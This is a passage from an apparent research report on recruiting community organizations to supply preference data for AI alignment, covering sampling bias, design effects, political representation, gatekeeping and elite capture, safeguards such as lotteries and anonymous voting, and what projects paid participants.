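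The table shows what varied between the people in each comparison.

| Study | Who the raters were | How researchers found them | Organized discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Different | Different | None |
| Goyal and colleagues | Different | Same vendor and screening | None |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Same entry requirements, otherwise unmatched | Different | None |
| Waseem | Different | Different | None |
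| Qadri and colleagues | No comparison group | No comparison group | Everyone took part |

Goyal and colleagues come closest to isolating one explanation, who the raters are, and they found a small average effect. *A Penny for Your Prompts* shows that the recruitment route can matter a great deal, but it compared two commercial platforms. None of these studies measured the effect of discussion.

### A direct comparison

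To test the effect of working through community organizations, researchers would have to vary recruitment and discussion separately within one community. They could choose Spanish speakers in 40 American towns that each have a local Spanish-speaking association. The association would recruit participants in 20 randomly chosen towns, and a crowdwork platform would recruit them in the other 20. Assigning whole towns would let the associations reach people who have never used a platform. Alternatively, the researchers could use a single list of people, sending half of them invitations from the association and the rest invitations from a company. That would isolate the effect of who invites them, but it would exclude everyone not on the list.

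Within each town, half the participants, again chosen at random, would discuss the questions before judging the answers, and the other half would judge alone. Crowdworkers from outside the community would also judge the answers, to show how much membership affects the judgments. Everyone would receive the same pay, instructions and pairs of answers.

The invented results below show the percentage of people in each group who prefer answer A.

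| Participants | Judged alone | Judged after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders from a platform | 70% | Not tested |
| Community members from a platform | 55% | 45% |
| Community members from an association | 50% | 42% |

In this example, ordinary crowdworkers and an association's workshop differ by 28 percentage points (70% versus 42%). Belonging to the community accounts for 15 of those points, discussion for 8 and recruitment for 5, but a project that compared only these two groups might credit the association with all 28. A developer that recruited community members through a platform and paid them to hold a discussion would come within 3 points of the association's result.

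Researchers need about 390 people in each recruitment group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% on one pair of answers, at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 50% and 55%, they need about 1,560. Discussion raises the number, because people who talk to each other end up with similar views. With discussion groups of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7. People in the same town may also resemble each other, which would raise it again. Using many pairs of answers would help, but workshops with a few dozen people could detect only very large effects.

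Participants recruited by either route should be told to follow their own opinions and not an external standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave this instruction to 3,603 annotators hired through a data-labelling platform. Participants shouldn't have to pass a screening test with correct answers, because it would remove some of the differences the experiment is meant to detect. They should also judge concrete situations and state which value they put first. Yao and colleagues found that abstract questionnaires only weakly predict people's priorities in specific cases, and that people may prefer an answer for its style even when they don't share its values.

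Finally, researchers would train a copy of the same model on each group's judgments, using equal amounts of data. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on each of their three pools' ratings, so this is practical. New judges, drawn at random from the community's households, would compare the models' answers without knowing which model gave which answer. In Montréal, people who had supplied the training data also judged the result, which could favour a model that reflects what they learned in the workshops.

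With the formula and settings from the earlier training example, a model trained on the platform members' 55% would give answer A about 88% of the time, while one trained on the association members' 50% would give it half the time. Training would amplify chance differences between the datasets in the same way, so the researchers would need to train several models on random parts of each dataset and check that models from different recruitment routes differ more than models from the same route.

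## Whom does input from an organization represent?

When a charity tells an AI developer what disabled people want from a chatbot, the developer should ask whether the people the charity heard from resemble disabled people in general (statistical representation) and whether the charity is entitled to speak for disabled people (political representation).

Groups that resemble a community often lack the authority to decide for it, and vice versa. A random sample of 1,000 Welsh speakers would closely resemble Welsh speakers as a whole, but nobody chose those 1,000 to make decisions for the rest. Elected councillors are often older than their voters, yet they are entitled to decide on their behalf. In Coyne's terms, statistical representation makes the input good evidence of what a community thinks, while political representation can give it authority.

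### Why a larger sample of members does not help

Suppose, in an invented example, that 20% of a community belong to local organizations. A developer wants to know whether its chatbot should follow a certain rule, which 70% of members and 45% of non-members favour. Support in the whole community is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%

so the community is evenly split. A developer that asks only members will hear that 70% are in favour.

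Asking more members reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't remove its 20-point bias. With 100 members, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 10,000 members it is 0.9 points, so the developer would be very confident in a figure that is 20 points too high. A random sample of 100 people from the whole community would usually give an estimate between 40% and 60%. A random sample of six people has a standard error of about 20 points, so its estimate would typically be no further off than a survey of every member of every organization.

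The size of the error is

share of non-members × (members' support − non-members' support)

which here is 0.8 × 25, or 20 points. If 80% of the community belonged to an organization, as might happen in a small language group with one large association, the error would be only 5 points. It would disappear if members and non-members agreed. But the developer can't know how far they agree without asking some non-members. If it asked 50 members and 50 non-members and weighted their answers by their shares of the community, it would get the right result on average, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Adjusting a members-only sample for age and sex would not achieve this unless age and sex explained why members and non-members disagree.

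The 70% figure would be right for a chatbot that only members use, so the developer also has to decide which community it is asking about. Smart and colleagues note that a colonial border separated Hausa communities in Nigeria from those in Niger. An association that enrolled every Hausa speaker in Nigeria would still leave out those in Niger.

### Why 500 people can count as 147

People in the same organization hear the same news, know the same leaders and influence each other, so their answers tend to be alike. In a second invented example, a project recruits 500 people from 20 organizations, 25 from each. The correlation between the answers of two members of the same organization is 0.10. The formula used for discussion groups in the proposed experiment then gives what statisticians call the design effect:

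1 + (25 − 1) × 0.10 = 3.4

Dividing 500 by 3.4 gives 147, so the sample provides about as much information as 147 people chosen independently would. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is about 8 points instead of 4. The table shows how the result changes with other ways of recruiting.

| Organizations | People from each | Total people | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
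|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 3.4 | 147 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 10.9 | 183 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.4 | 357 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 3.4 | 735 |

Quadrupling the number of people from the same 20 organizations adds very little precision. However many members take part, they are equivalent to at most 200 independent people, which is the number of organizations divided by the correlation (20 / 0.10). With five organizations, the limit is 50. Adding organizations therefore improves precision much more than adding members does.

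These figures also assume that the project picked its organizations at random. Researchers usually find organizations through people they know, so the organizations may resemble each other too. The design effect also measures only precision, so if all 500 people are members, it doesn't capture the error from leaving out non-members.

### Who is missing from platforms and surveys

The usual alternatives also have gaps in whom they represent. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the people who rated answers for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. All lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. About 81% were white, close to the 82% in the 2021 census of England and Wales. But only 3% were 65 or over, compared with nearly a fifth of the British population.

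Newer studies also include few older people. Of the 1,095 participants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), 46 (4.2%) were over 60. Researchers could give these 46 more weight, but estimates of older people's opinions would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Weighting also can't account for the opinions of older people who would never join such a study. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed 400 people, six of them 65 or over. Two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 came from countries in the lowest of the study's three income groups.

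Online recruitment draws from a skewed population because, as Smart and colleagues point out, men, city residents, and people with more money and education are more likely to have internet access. A pensioners' club or a village health group that meets in person could reach some of the people it misses. However, an organization that recruits its own members online may have the same gaps as a platform, or worse ones.

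### Who joins a volunteer project

The best evidence on this comes from volunteer communities that formed to build AI datasets. They differ from charities and congregations, which exist for other reasons, but they show who comes forward when a project relies on enthusiasm. Unlike Samiksha, they also produced data used to train models.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which over 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked chatbot conversations. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The researchers fine-tuned several models on the conversations and used the volunteers' rankings to train reward models. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% of the 270 respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the researchers had advertised the survey on the project's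 Discord channel, where the most active contributors were likely to see it. The figures may be wrong for the volunteers as a whole, but they may be fairly accurate for the people who contributed the most data.

A small number of very active users supplied a large part of the dataset. English dominates because the project grew out of English-speaking programmers' communities. Spanish is the second most common language because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project, so a few people's followers helped determine which languages the data covered. The volunteers also worked from the organizers' guidelines. Kilcher and colleagues found that the trained models followed these guidelines closely, so the models learned the organizers' idea of a good answer as well as the volunteers'.

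Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, led Aya, a project that aimed to cover many more languages. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up, and that the project collected 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages. About 68% of the participants were men, 28.5% were women, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had 346 participants, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each.

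Volunteering did bring in languages that AI developers tend to neglect. African languages made up 14 of the 101 that Aya originally planned to cover but accounted for 27.4% of the contributions. European languages made up 42 of the 101, yet all regions outside Asia and Africa, including Europe and Latin America, accounted for only 13.8%. Volunteers for Telugu, a language of southern India, made sure to include *sathakam* poems, a traditional form that chatbots had barely learned.

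But most volunteers contributed little, and one or two people wrote much of the data for some languages. *Aya Dataset* warns that the French data might be full of French history and food while neglecting French speakers in Québec, Togo and Senegal. A model trained on such data may learn a few individuals' view of their culture, even if the project lists many contributors. The project also lost a group of 35 volunteers working on Burmese, who started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

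Even a large contribution may not reach the model. Wolof, a West African language, was not on Aya's original list, but volunteers wrote enough for the dataset to include it. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the team then had to leave Wolof out of training.

A developer could try to avoid recruitment by learning a community's norms from what its members accept online. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) collected responses that had survived moderation or attracted engagement in online communities, and converted them into points in a space where similar texts lie close together. For a new question, their method finds similar past discussions and prefers the answer closest to the replies the community accepted. These inferred preferences can replace human rankings in training. In communities that included support groups for people with eating disorders, human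 raters, experts and AI judges preferred the resulting models' answers to those of models adapted in other ways.

This method still gives no influence to someone who reads a forum every day but never posts or votes, and it gives moderators a great deal. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that accepted content reflects the people most able or willing to participate, and that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent. An organization can at least ask its quieter members what they think.

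### Speaking for people who did not elect you

After protests at meetings of the World Trade Organization and other international bodies in 1999 and 2000, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" It objected that campaign groups were influencing governments and companies without having to face voters. The question also applies to a charity that advises an AI company.

Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation is a claim that others can accept or reject, rather than simply a fact that elections create. Members of parliament, campaigners and rock stars can all make such claims. In each one, a *maker* offers an *audience* a *subject* that stands for an *object*, which is related to a *referent*. Suppose a charity's director tells a developer that the charity speaks for disabled people, who want a chatbot to treat them as independent adults. The director is the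 maker, the developer is the audience, and the charity is the subject. The object is the director's picture of disabled people as wanting independence above all. The referent is actual disabled people, some of whom may want more protection. Saward compares the gap between object and referent to the gap between a Rembrandt self-portrait and Rembrandt himself. A director who knows the members well can describe them more accurately, but the developer still receives the director's picture of them.

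The maker of a claim of representation can be different from its subject, the person said to represent others. In the paper on Samiksha's pilot, Hamna and colleagues call the data workers "representative end users", although the workers were young and nearly all university-educated.

When an organization claims to represent people, they can dispute the claim, which Saward calls "reading back": "who are you to tell me what I want?" Such a claim can silence people by making it look as if they have already spoken, but it can also help them by naming a group whose members can then object as members. People can dispute a claim only if they hear about it. Campaigners usually make their claims in public, but if an organization sends a developer 5,000 preference judgments, the people it claims to represent may never find out.

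Saward mainly wants to explain how such claims work, not to decide which are justified. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* amends his account by separating kinds of representing, such as acting for people and portraying them. It also revives the older idea that representatives ought to respond to the people they represent. An organization that describes its clients' problems to a developer is portraying those clients. If it then negotiates which answer a chatbot should give them, it is acting for them, and they have a stronger case for a say in its position.

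### Who authorizes an organization

In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Montanaro takes *The Economist*'s question seriously but rejects the idea that only elections can make someone a legitimate representative. She distinguishes an organization's *claimed constituency*, the people it claims to represent, from its *authorizing constituency*, the people who can approve its actions and hold it to account. The musician Bono, for example, claimed to represent Africans affected by poverty and disease, but he sought authorization from the more than 7 million members of ONE, the campaign organization he co-founded. If few of those members were among the Africans he claimed to represent, he might still have helped those Africans, but not in a recognizably democratic way.

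An organization that advises a developer might get its authority from its members, its board or its donors. If the developer pays for the advice and can end the contract, it may have more control over the organization than the people the organization speaks for do.

Montanaro also holds that a claim to represent a group succeeds only if the relevant decision-makers recognize it. The World Bank, for instance, included Oxfam in talks on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor. By the same reasoning, a developer can make an organization a community's representative by treating it as one, possibly even if the organization objects. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, points out that people often become representatives unwillingly or without knowing it. In a later talk, Salkin adds that an audience can give someone this role without the represented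 group's authorization.

According to Hamna and colleagues, the healthcare organizations in Samiksha's pilot tried to avoid speaking for users by stressing that their observations were "not a substitute for actual user input". A developer that presented their advice as what Indian patients want would be making a claim the organizations had declined to make.

Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, thinks groups like Oxfam should be judged by whether they misuse their power, and that it is beside the point that nobody elected them. Her opening example is a provision of a 2010 US law that requires companies to show that minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo did not contribute to the conflict there. ENOUGH and Global Witness, campaign groups based in the United States and the United Kingdom, led the support for this provision. An unelected organization might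 use its access to an AI company well by reporting a dangerous answer, or misuse it by requesting a rule that suits its donors.

This covers cases that the idea of representation misses. For example, every member of a congregation could approve its advice to a developer, and the advice could still harm people outside the congregation. But Montanaro has a good reason for keeping the idea. An organization that does not count as a representative may seem accountable only to its members and funders, not to the people whose interests it invokes. A developer would do well to ask both whether the community authorized an organization and what the organization did with its influence.

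People may be content with a spokesperson they never elected. The Loop's *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy* describes an experiment in Sweden, Germany, Italy and Romania in which activists could affect the satisfaction with democracy of people who shared their views, particularly those who had voted for a party that was not in government. This gives some support to unelected representation, but these activists agreed with the people they spoke for. The difficulty for a community organization is representing people who disagree with it.

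### Authorization, accountability and the chance to object

Suppose a developer took the Second Life Project's rule that legal counsel always comes before contact with a parole officer and copied it into the constitution of a chatbot used across the United States.

The members who voted on the rule authorized it for their own chatbot, but nobody else on parole did. If the developer copied the rule, it would be claiming that the rule represents hundreds of thousands of people rather than a community of about 150, even though no one else had authorized it. The rule might still be good advice for most of them, but the vote in San Francisco would not show that they wanted it.

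Accountability would suffer too. If the rule caused trouble, members could amend their own chatbot's constitution but not the company's. A man in Texas who missed a reporting deadline because he was waiting for a lawyer could not vote in the Second Life Project or remove its leaders.

He could not object beforehand either, because he would not know that the rule existed or where it came from. Montanaro treats this as a loss in itself. In *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, she argues that claims of representation give people a chance to determine who they are and what they want, by accepting or rejecting what others say on their behalf. They can't do this if only the organization and the company know about the claim.

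A developer could address much of this by publishing the proposed rule, along with who approved it and how many disagreed, and then inviting objections from people outside the organization. It should do so before training because, although it can quickly change a sentence in a constitution, it would generally have to retrain a reward model to remove one organization's judgments.

Strict tests of representation can exclude the groups that most need a spokesperson, because they are often the least able to hold a vote. People without legal immigration status, for example, may not want to appear on any membership list. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin describes informal representation as a potential lifeline for groups that lack formal representation, but warns that these groups have little recourse against their spokespeople. Ignoring a migrants' charity because its clients did not elect it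 would be a mistake, but its lack of a mandate is a good reason to check its advice with some of those clients before making a rule on their behalf.

### Finding harms that others miss

Defenders of community organizations can reply that an organization doesn't need to resemble or speak for a whole population if its job is to find harms that others miss. One credible report is enough to show that a problem exists. If a helpline reports that a developer's chatbot gives dangerous advice to people whose partners monitor their phones, the developer can test this by asking the chatbot. The result doesn't depend on whether the helpline's callers are typical.

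Random samples are poor at finding rare problems. If a problem affects one person in 1,000, a random sample of 100 people has less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected. A developer would need to sample about 3,000 people for a 95% chance, and an affected person might still not mention the problem. An organization that deals with the problem every week could describe it in an hour.

Samiksha's pilot offers some modest examples. The healthcare organizations reported that women may find it easier to ask a chatbot sensitive questions than to ask their families, and that some people delay seeing a doctor because of the cost. They also said that chatbots need to handle dialects. Partly because of this advice, the team kept reproductive health as a topic but let data workers skip it. A representative survey might have found the same needs, but only if it had included questions about them.

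The reply therefore applies when organizations suggest topics, write test questions, report factual errors or propose rules for other people to judge. It also applies when a developer writes training examples to correct an error, provided the developer can check the correction independently.

An organization's input is not a sound basis for estimating how common a harm is or how many people prefer an answer. If a charity reports 50 complaints about one kind of answer and 5 about another, the difference may reflect who contacts the charity. For the same reason, a developer can't conclude from an organization's silence that a harm doesn't exist. For example, people who want to leave a congregation are unlikely to ask its leaders to report a chatbot's poor advice about leaving.

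It also does not justify training a model on members' preference judgments as if they were the community's. In the first invented example, those judgments would teach the model that the community favours a rule on which it is evenly split. Weighting each organization separately would not help, because non-members would still be missing.

Finding a harm also doesn't settle what to do about it. A developer could check the Second Life Project's warning about parole therapists without asking how many people on parole the project represents. But people on parole may disagree about whether a chatbot should always tell them to call a lawyer first. To answer that question, the developer needs either a fair sample of them or someone they have authorized to decide.

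## Who decides which organizations and which members are heard?

A developer or researcher picks a community organization, and the organization's leaders usually pick which members give their opinions on a chatbot. A facilitator, who runs the discussion, then picks which remarks to write down. They are all gatekeepers, meaning they control which people or views reach a project.

Small biases in these choices compound. Suppose 30% of a community oppose a rule for a chatbot, and at each step an opponent's view is 80% as likely to get through as a supporter's. Opponents hold 25.5% of the remaining views after the developer picks organizations, 21.5% after leaders pick members, and 18% in the facilitator's notes. The developer will believe that 18% of the community object, rather than 30%, even if nobody excluded opponents on purpose. Removing the bias from one step would raise the final figure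 only to 21.5%.

### How researchers find organizations

The University of Michigan study mentioned earlier gives the most detail on how AI researchers choose whom to approach. Kim and colleagues sorted 37 participatory AI projects by how they found participants, counting a project under each method it used.

| How the project found people | Projects (of 37) |
|---|---|
| Through organizations | 22 |
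| Through social media, websites, posters and other media | 17 |
| Through personal networks | 10 |
| At events such as conferences and village meetings | 6 |
| Not documented for at least one group | 5 |

The category in the first row also includes universities, employers, online communities and crowdwork platforms, so not all of its 22 projects used community organizations. Most of the 37 projects were unrelated to language models and dealt with subjects such as wildlife conservation, housing and farming.

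Researchers made the first contact in 24 of the 37 projects and participants in only 5. In 4 projects, researchers and participants overlapped too much to separate, and in 6 it was unclear who had approached at least one of the groups. For 20 projects, the published record does not fully explain how everyone involved was recruited. If a group is missing from one of these, an outsider can't tell whether it refused, never replied or was never invited.

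Kim and colleagues also contacted ten researchers they knew had experience with such projects and interviewed five, four at universities and one at a nonprofit. All five relied heavily on personal networks to find partners, and one said of recruitment that "a lot of it is vibes". Cold calls to organizations that didn't know them had mixed results. Some organizations never answered, and some of the resulting collaborations were short or disappointing. One interviewee thought an unexpected offer of payment could come across as "weird marketing research". Interviewees recommended showing examples of earlier projects, stressing the pay and explaining what the organization could contribute that others couldn't. They also found cold calls easier if they had a reputation in the community, which favours researchers who are already well connected.

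Sensible ways of finding partners can exclude some organizations. One interviewee had good results from approaching a nonprofit's director of advocacy or programming, since having such a post suggests the nonprofit has time to collaborate. But this favours organizations large enough to employ one. Another interviewee regretted leaving out a group and felt even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing. Including the group could have added years to the study because of formalities such as ethics review.

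The study's main weakness is that it includes no interviews with community organizations, so its explanations of why they ignore researchers come from the researchers' side. Five people are also too few to show how common any of these experiences is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own networks influenced whom they interviewed, which may have made reliance on networks look more common than it is.

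However, another interview study, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), found much the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu spoke to 18 "participation brokers", who bring outsiders into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something engineers can use. The brokers worked in Africa, South Asia, Latin America, Oceania, Europe and the United States, and in every region they depended on existing relationships. Most of the projects were the brokers' own idea. They found it easier to involve a system's users than people who are affected by it but don't use it, and one said of medical algorithms that "we're nowhere near having patients participate". Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a good reputation among researchers, so ordinary practice may be worse. They did not interview any participants either.

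Academics are expected to describe their methods, but a company such as Anthropic can choose which religious groups to meet without disclosing which ones it left out.

### Which members get to speak

AI researchers know little about what happens inside the organizations they work with. *Terms of Care* (2026), for example, worked with three disability organizations on how disabled people could govern data about themselves, but left it to future research to observe directly how the organizations make decisions.

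Development economists have studied this question for much longer. In the decade or so before 2013, the World Bank put almost $85 billion into local participation, including projects that let villages and neighbourhoods help decide how to use aid. Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of participation and decentralization in *Localizing Development*. Participants were more often men, and tended to be richer, better educated, of higher social status and better connected politically than non-participants. In rural Pakistan, members of community organizations backed by an anti-poverty fund owned twice as much land on average as non-members and had almost an extra year of schooling.

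This can lead to elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members steer its decisions or resources for their own benefit. Mansuri and Rao found that capture tends to be worse in places that are poor, remote or unequal, or where few people can read.

Outside money can also change who belongs to a group. A project in Kenya provided leadership training and farm supplies to small self-help groups, whose members were mostly poor women with little education. It spent $674 per group, while similar groups outside the project typically had only $243 in assets. The groups then attracted better-educated members, who took over leadership positions, and older women became more likely to leave. An AI developer that pays a small association generously for its members' judgments could likewise drive away the people it wanted to hear from.

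Leaders who dominate a process do not always abuse it. In an Indonesian programme against urban poverty, community boards run by elites delivered more to the poor than boards that seemed more egalitarian. The researchers had chosen these communities partly for their strong social ties, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Mansuri and Rao conclude from the wider evidence that elites who take control of a process often do not use it for the benefit of others.

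A developer can't tell whether an organization represents its members' wishes just by asking them if they are satisfied. In Jamaica, projects matched the wishes of most residents in only two of the five communities studied, yet about 80% of the people surveyed were satisfied. The leaders may have known better what was feasible, or people may have been afraid to criticize them.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Leaders may have less reason to capture a process that sets a chatbot's rules than one in which villagers compete for roads and wells, because the rules bring leaders little material benefit. The risk of capture is greater when the developer pays the organization or when the rules concern the leaders' own authority. For example, a pastor has a personal interest in how a chatbot answers a teenager who doubts the church's teaching.

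Even someone who speaks for a group without self-interest may differ from most of its members, because the advantages that bring people into that position often set them apart from the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a journalist who offered him a story about a low-income community because he is Black and she is not. But Táíwò was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and neither he nor the journalist had lived in such a community. If he had grown up in one, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

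Táíwò accepts that deferring to such a person is often an improvement, because they may know more than anyone else present. But he objects to making deference the rule, because it doesn't change who gets to take part in the discussion. A disabled policy officer with a law degree, for instance, could teach a developer's staff a great deal about disability but might know little about life in a care home.

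As an alternative, he points to Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about the smell and colour of their water after the city changed its supply in 2014. They handed out sample kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists who could test for lead, and together they discredited a state report that had left out two contaminated samples. The official in charge of the change was African American, like many residents, so having someone of the same race in power had not protected them. An AI developer could follow this example by helping members test a chatbot and collect its bad answers themselves, instead of inviting one of them to a meeting. This works best for errors that members can demonstrate, and less well when they disagree about what a good answer would be.

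### What facilitators leave out

Facilitators can influence a group's conclusions without misreporting anything. In São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off west Africa, about 5% of adults attended small meetings on how to spend the income from newly discovered oil. The organizers assigned discussion leaders at random, so differences between groups should reflect the leaders rather than the people who came. According to Mansuri and Rao, groups led by women were more likely than those led by men to put local clinics ahead of hospitals. Meetings led by women or by older people also reached much more agreement.

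If one facilitator runs every session for an AI project, the developer can't separate the community's opinions from that person's influence. The developer could randomly assign several facilitators to sessions and compare their results. With a handful of sessions, it would detect only large differences, but those are the most likely to mislead it.

Views can also disappear when someone turns a conversation into data. Some of the brokers told Cooper and Zafiroglu that participants grew frustrated when a discussion of their problems narrowed to the labels a model needed. The brokers could decide which categories existed. In STELA, two researchers similarly turned participants' remarks into rules. Mushkani warns that organizations can take up a community's input selectively while keeping control of the agenda. Participants could catch some of these omissions if they compared the notes with the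 finished rules before the developer used them.

In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to holding workshops away from where a group normally makes decisions. They propose partnering with online communities and using the documents and discussions those communities already produce. A forum's debate over its own rules, for example, would show the arguments on both sides in members' own words. This would make a project less dependent on a facilitator but give moderators and frequent posters more influence. They argue for the approach but do not test it.

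### Why gatekeepers can be worth having

Some people will talk to a developer only if someone they trust makes the introduction. Several projects in the Michigan review, including a trial of HIV prevention among homeless young people, recruited through institutions that already worked with the people concerned. Health researchers sometimes have other ways to reach people. Kim and colleagues cite one health paper on contacting people through phone numbers in medical records and another on recruiting through a combination of organizations, clinics, advertisements and word of mouth. AI developers seldom have a list of deaf people or recent migrants, for example, so they depend more on organizations that do.

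Gatekeepers can also protect members from exploitative research. One Michigan interviewee said community groups had made clear that they would not accept researchers who turn up, collect material for a paper and leave. An organization can negotiate the terms of research, while an individual can usually only agree or decline to take part. Some of Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers worked with established organizations instead of forming new groups, to make the relationship less unequal.

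An organization can also refuse on its members' behalf. Zent and colleagues cite the deployment of a language model on r/changemyview, a discussion forum on Reddit, as an example of the harm that follows when members' values don't come first. If researchers had needed permission from someone who answered to the members, that person could have stopped the project. Kim and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a form of participation and learning from work on informed refusal in bioethics.

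A leader's refusal can also silence members who wanted to take part. Suppose an association of deaf people turns down a developer because it distrusts the company. The association may withhold its name, mailing list and staff time, but its members should remain free to answer a public invitation. The developer should still ask why the association refused, because the reason may apply to everyone else the developer plans to invite.

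### How well safeguards work

No safeguard covers the whole chain from choosing organizations to writing up what members said, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

**Several organizations per community.** Samiksha would have missed the disagreement about reassuring answers if it had interviewed only one health organization. There seems to be no research on how much each additional organization changes the result. Organizations found through the same contacts may share blind spots. It would probably help to look for organizations likely to disagree, such as one run by disabled people and one run by parents of disabled children.

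An open call reaches organizations outside the developer's network. However, Mansuri and Rao found that competitive applications can shut out the weakest communities. Publicity also reaches people unequally. India advertised a rural employment scheme nationwide, but better-off villagers still knew more about it than poor ones and were more likely to take part. An open call should therefore be easy to answer, perhaps with a phone call in the organization's own language, and the developer should still seek out groups that don't respond.

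Choosing members by lottery prevents leaders from picking their allies, if someone other than the leaders runs the lottery from a complete membership list. Members who are chosen may still decline, and leaders may still tell members what to say. Researchers do not appear to have compared members chosen by lottery with members chosen by leaders in an AI project, so the argument for lotteries relies mostly on the logic of sampling.

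A lottery can also reserve places for people an organization tends to overlook. The best evidence on reserved places comes from Indian village councils, where quotas for women and disadvantaged groups generally shifted decisions in their favour. Women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to run for an unreserved one later. Mansuri and Rao found almost no evidence on whether such quotas work in community development projects, which are more like an AI consultation than elected councils are.

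**Anonymous voting** is the safeguard with the strongest evidence, although the results are mixed. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) compared votes with meetings in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing projects such as roads and water supplies. Seventeen villages, picked at random, held a vote, and the other 32 decided at meetings. Turnout in the votes averaged 79%, or 807 people, while a typical meeting drew about 48.

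Each village chose one project for everyone and one proposed by women. Voting did not change the type of project chosen for everyone. It moved the women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but it also brought their type closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests their type shifted because the options on the ballot came from earlier neighbourhood meetings, which elites may have dominated more in poorer areas.

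The vote still made villagers much more satisfied with the choice, even where the type of project was the same. This is good for legitimacy, but it also means a developer could win members' approval by letting them vote on a list their leaders wrote. Members should be able to add their own options before an anonymous vote, as they can on Polis.

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, randomly assigned 250 villages in Afghanistan to choose projects by secret ballot or at consultation meetings. Compared with the meetings, the ballots reduced local elites' influence over the type of project and its location.

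Members who disagree with their leaders need a way to reach the developer directly. Another Indonesian experiment, which Mansuri and Rao describe, suggests when this will help. In some villages, the experimenters encouraged residents to attend meetings where officials had to account for spending on a new road. Less of the money for wages went missing, but the effect on total losses was negligible. Residents apparently noticed when wages were missing but found it harder to tell how much material had gone into the road. In other villages, officials knew that auditors would check the accounts, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. However, the audits also led to more of the jobs going to relatives of the village leader and other project organizers.

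In an AI project, members could easily spot a summary that misrepresents what they said, but they could not see whether a developer had dropped their ratings before training, so an outside auditor would have to check that. Complaints should be confidential, because members may depend on the organization for housing, advice or friendship.

Kim and colleagues recommend documenting refusals, failed approaches and the personal connections behind each partnership. They have built a small database, ParticipAIte, for researchers to record who was involved, who made the first contact, how they recruited people and what the invitation looked like. They haven't tested whether such records make the selection of organizations and members fairer.

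Evidence from Uganda suggests that publication can change behaviour. In the 1990s, Ugandan primary schools received only 13% of the government grants meant for their non-wage costs, while local officials and politicians took the rest. After the government began publishing each district's monthly payments in newspapers, schools closer to a newspaper outlet claimed more of what they were owed, probably because their head teachers knew how much to ask for. An AI developer's record would similarly need to reach an organization's members, in their own language, and tell them whom their leaders put forward and what the project wrote down as their view. Where publishing names could endanger people, as with undocumented migrants, the public version could describe the kind of organization instead.

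## What does it cost, how long does it take and who is paid?

Safeguards such as translated records, outside auditors and several organizations per community cost money. Projects seldom publish their full spending. Most report only what they paid participants, which can be a small part of the total.

### What projects have paid

Google DeepMind paid each of STELA's 44 participants $150 for a half-hour survey and a 90-minute focus group, which comes to $75 an hour and $6,600 in all. That total excludes whatever Bergman and colleagues spent on recruitment, experts and moderation.

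Samiksha's pilot paid its data workers by the task and did not pay the five healthcare organizations. Hamna and colleagues report that workers received 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each evaluation, or about 12 and 23 US cents at the time. The 810 new questions and 780 adapted ones therefore cost 15,900 rupees. If workers judged each answer and each pair of answers only once, the judging cost another 97,200 rupees, and the workers earned about $1,300 in total, a fifth of what STELA's participants received.

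Karya is known for paying well. TIME's *Manu Chopra*, a profile of Karya's co-founder, gives the minimum as $5 an hour, around 20 times the Indian minimum wage. In February 2026 NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported rates of $5 an hour for reading sentences aloud, $10 for harder work such as subtitling, and up to $25 for the most technical tasks. To earn $5 an hour in Samiksha's pilot, a worker would have needed to write a question every 84 seconds or complete an evaluation in under three minutes. Workers might have managed the evaluations at that speed, but probably not the questions, since Karya's staff reviewed the questions and asked for revisions. A worker who took five minutes over each question would have earned 120 rupees an hour, or $1.40.

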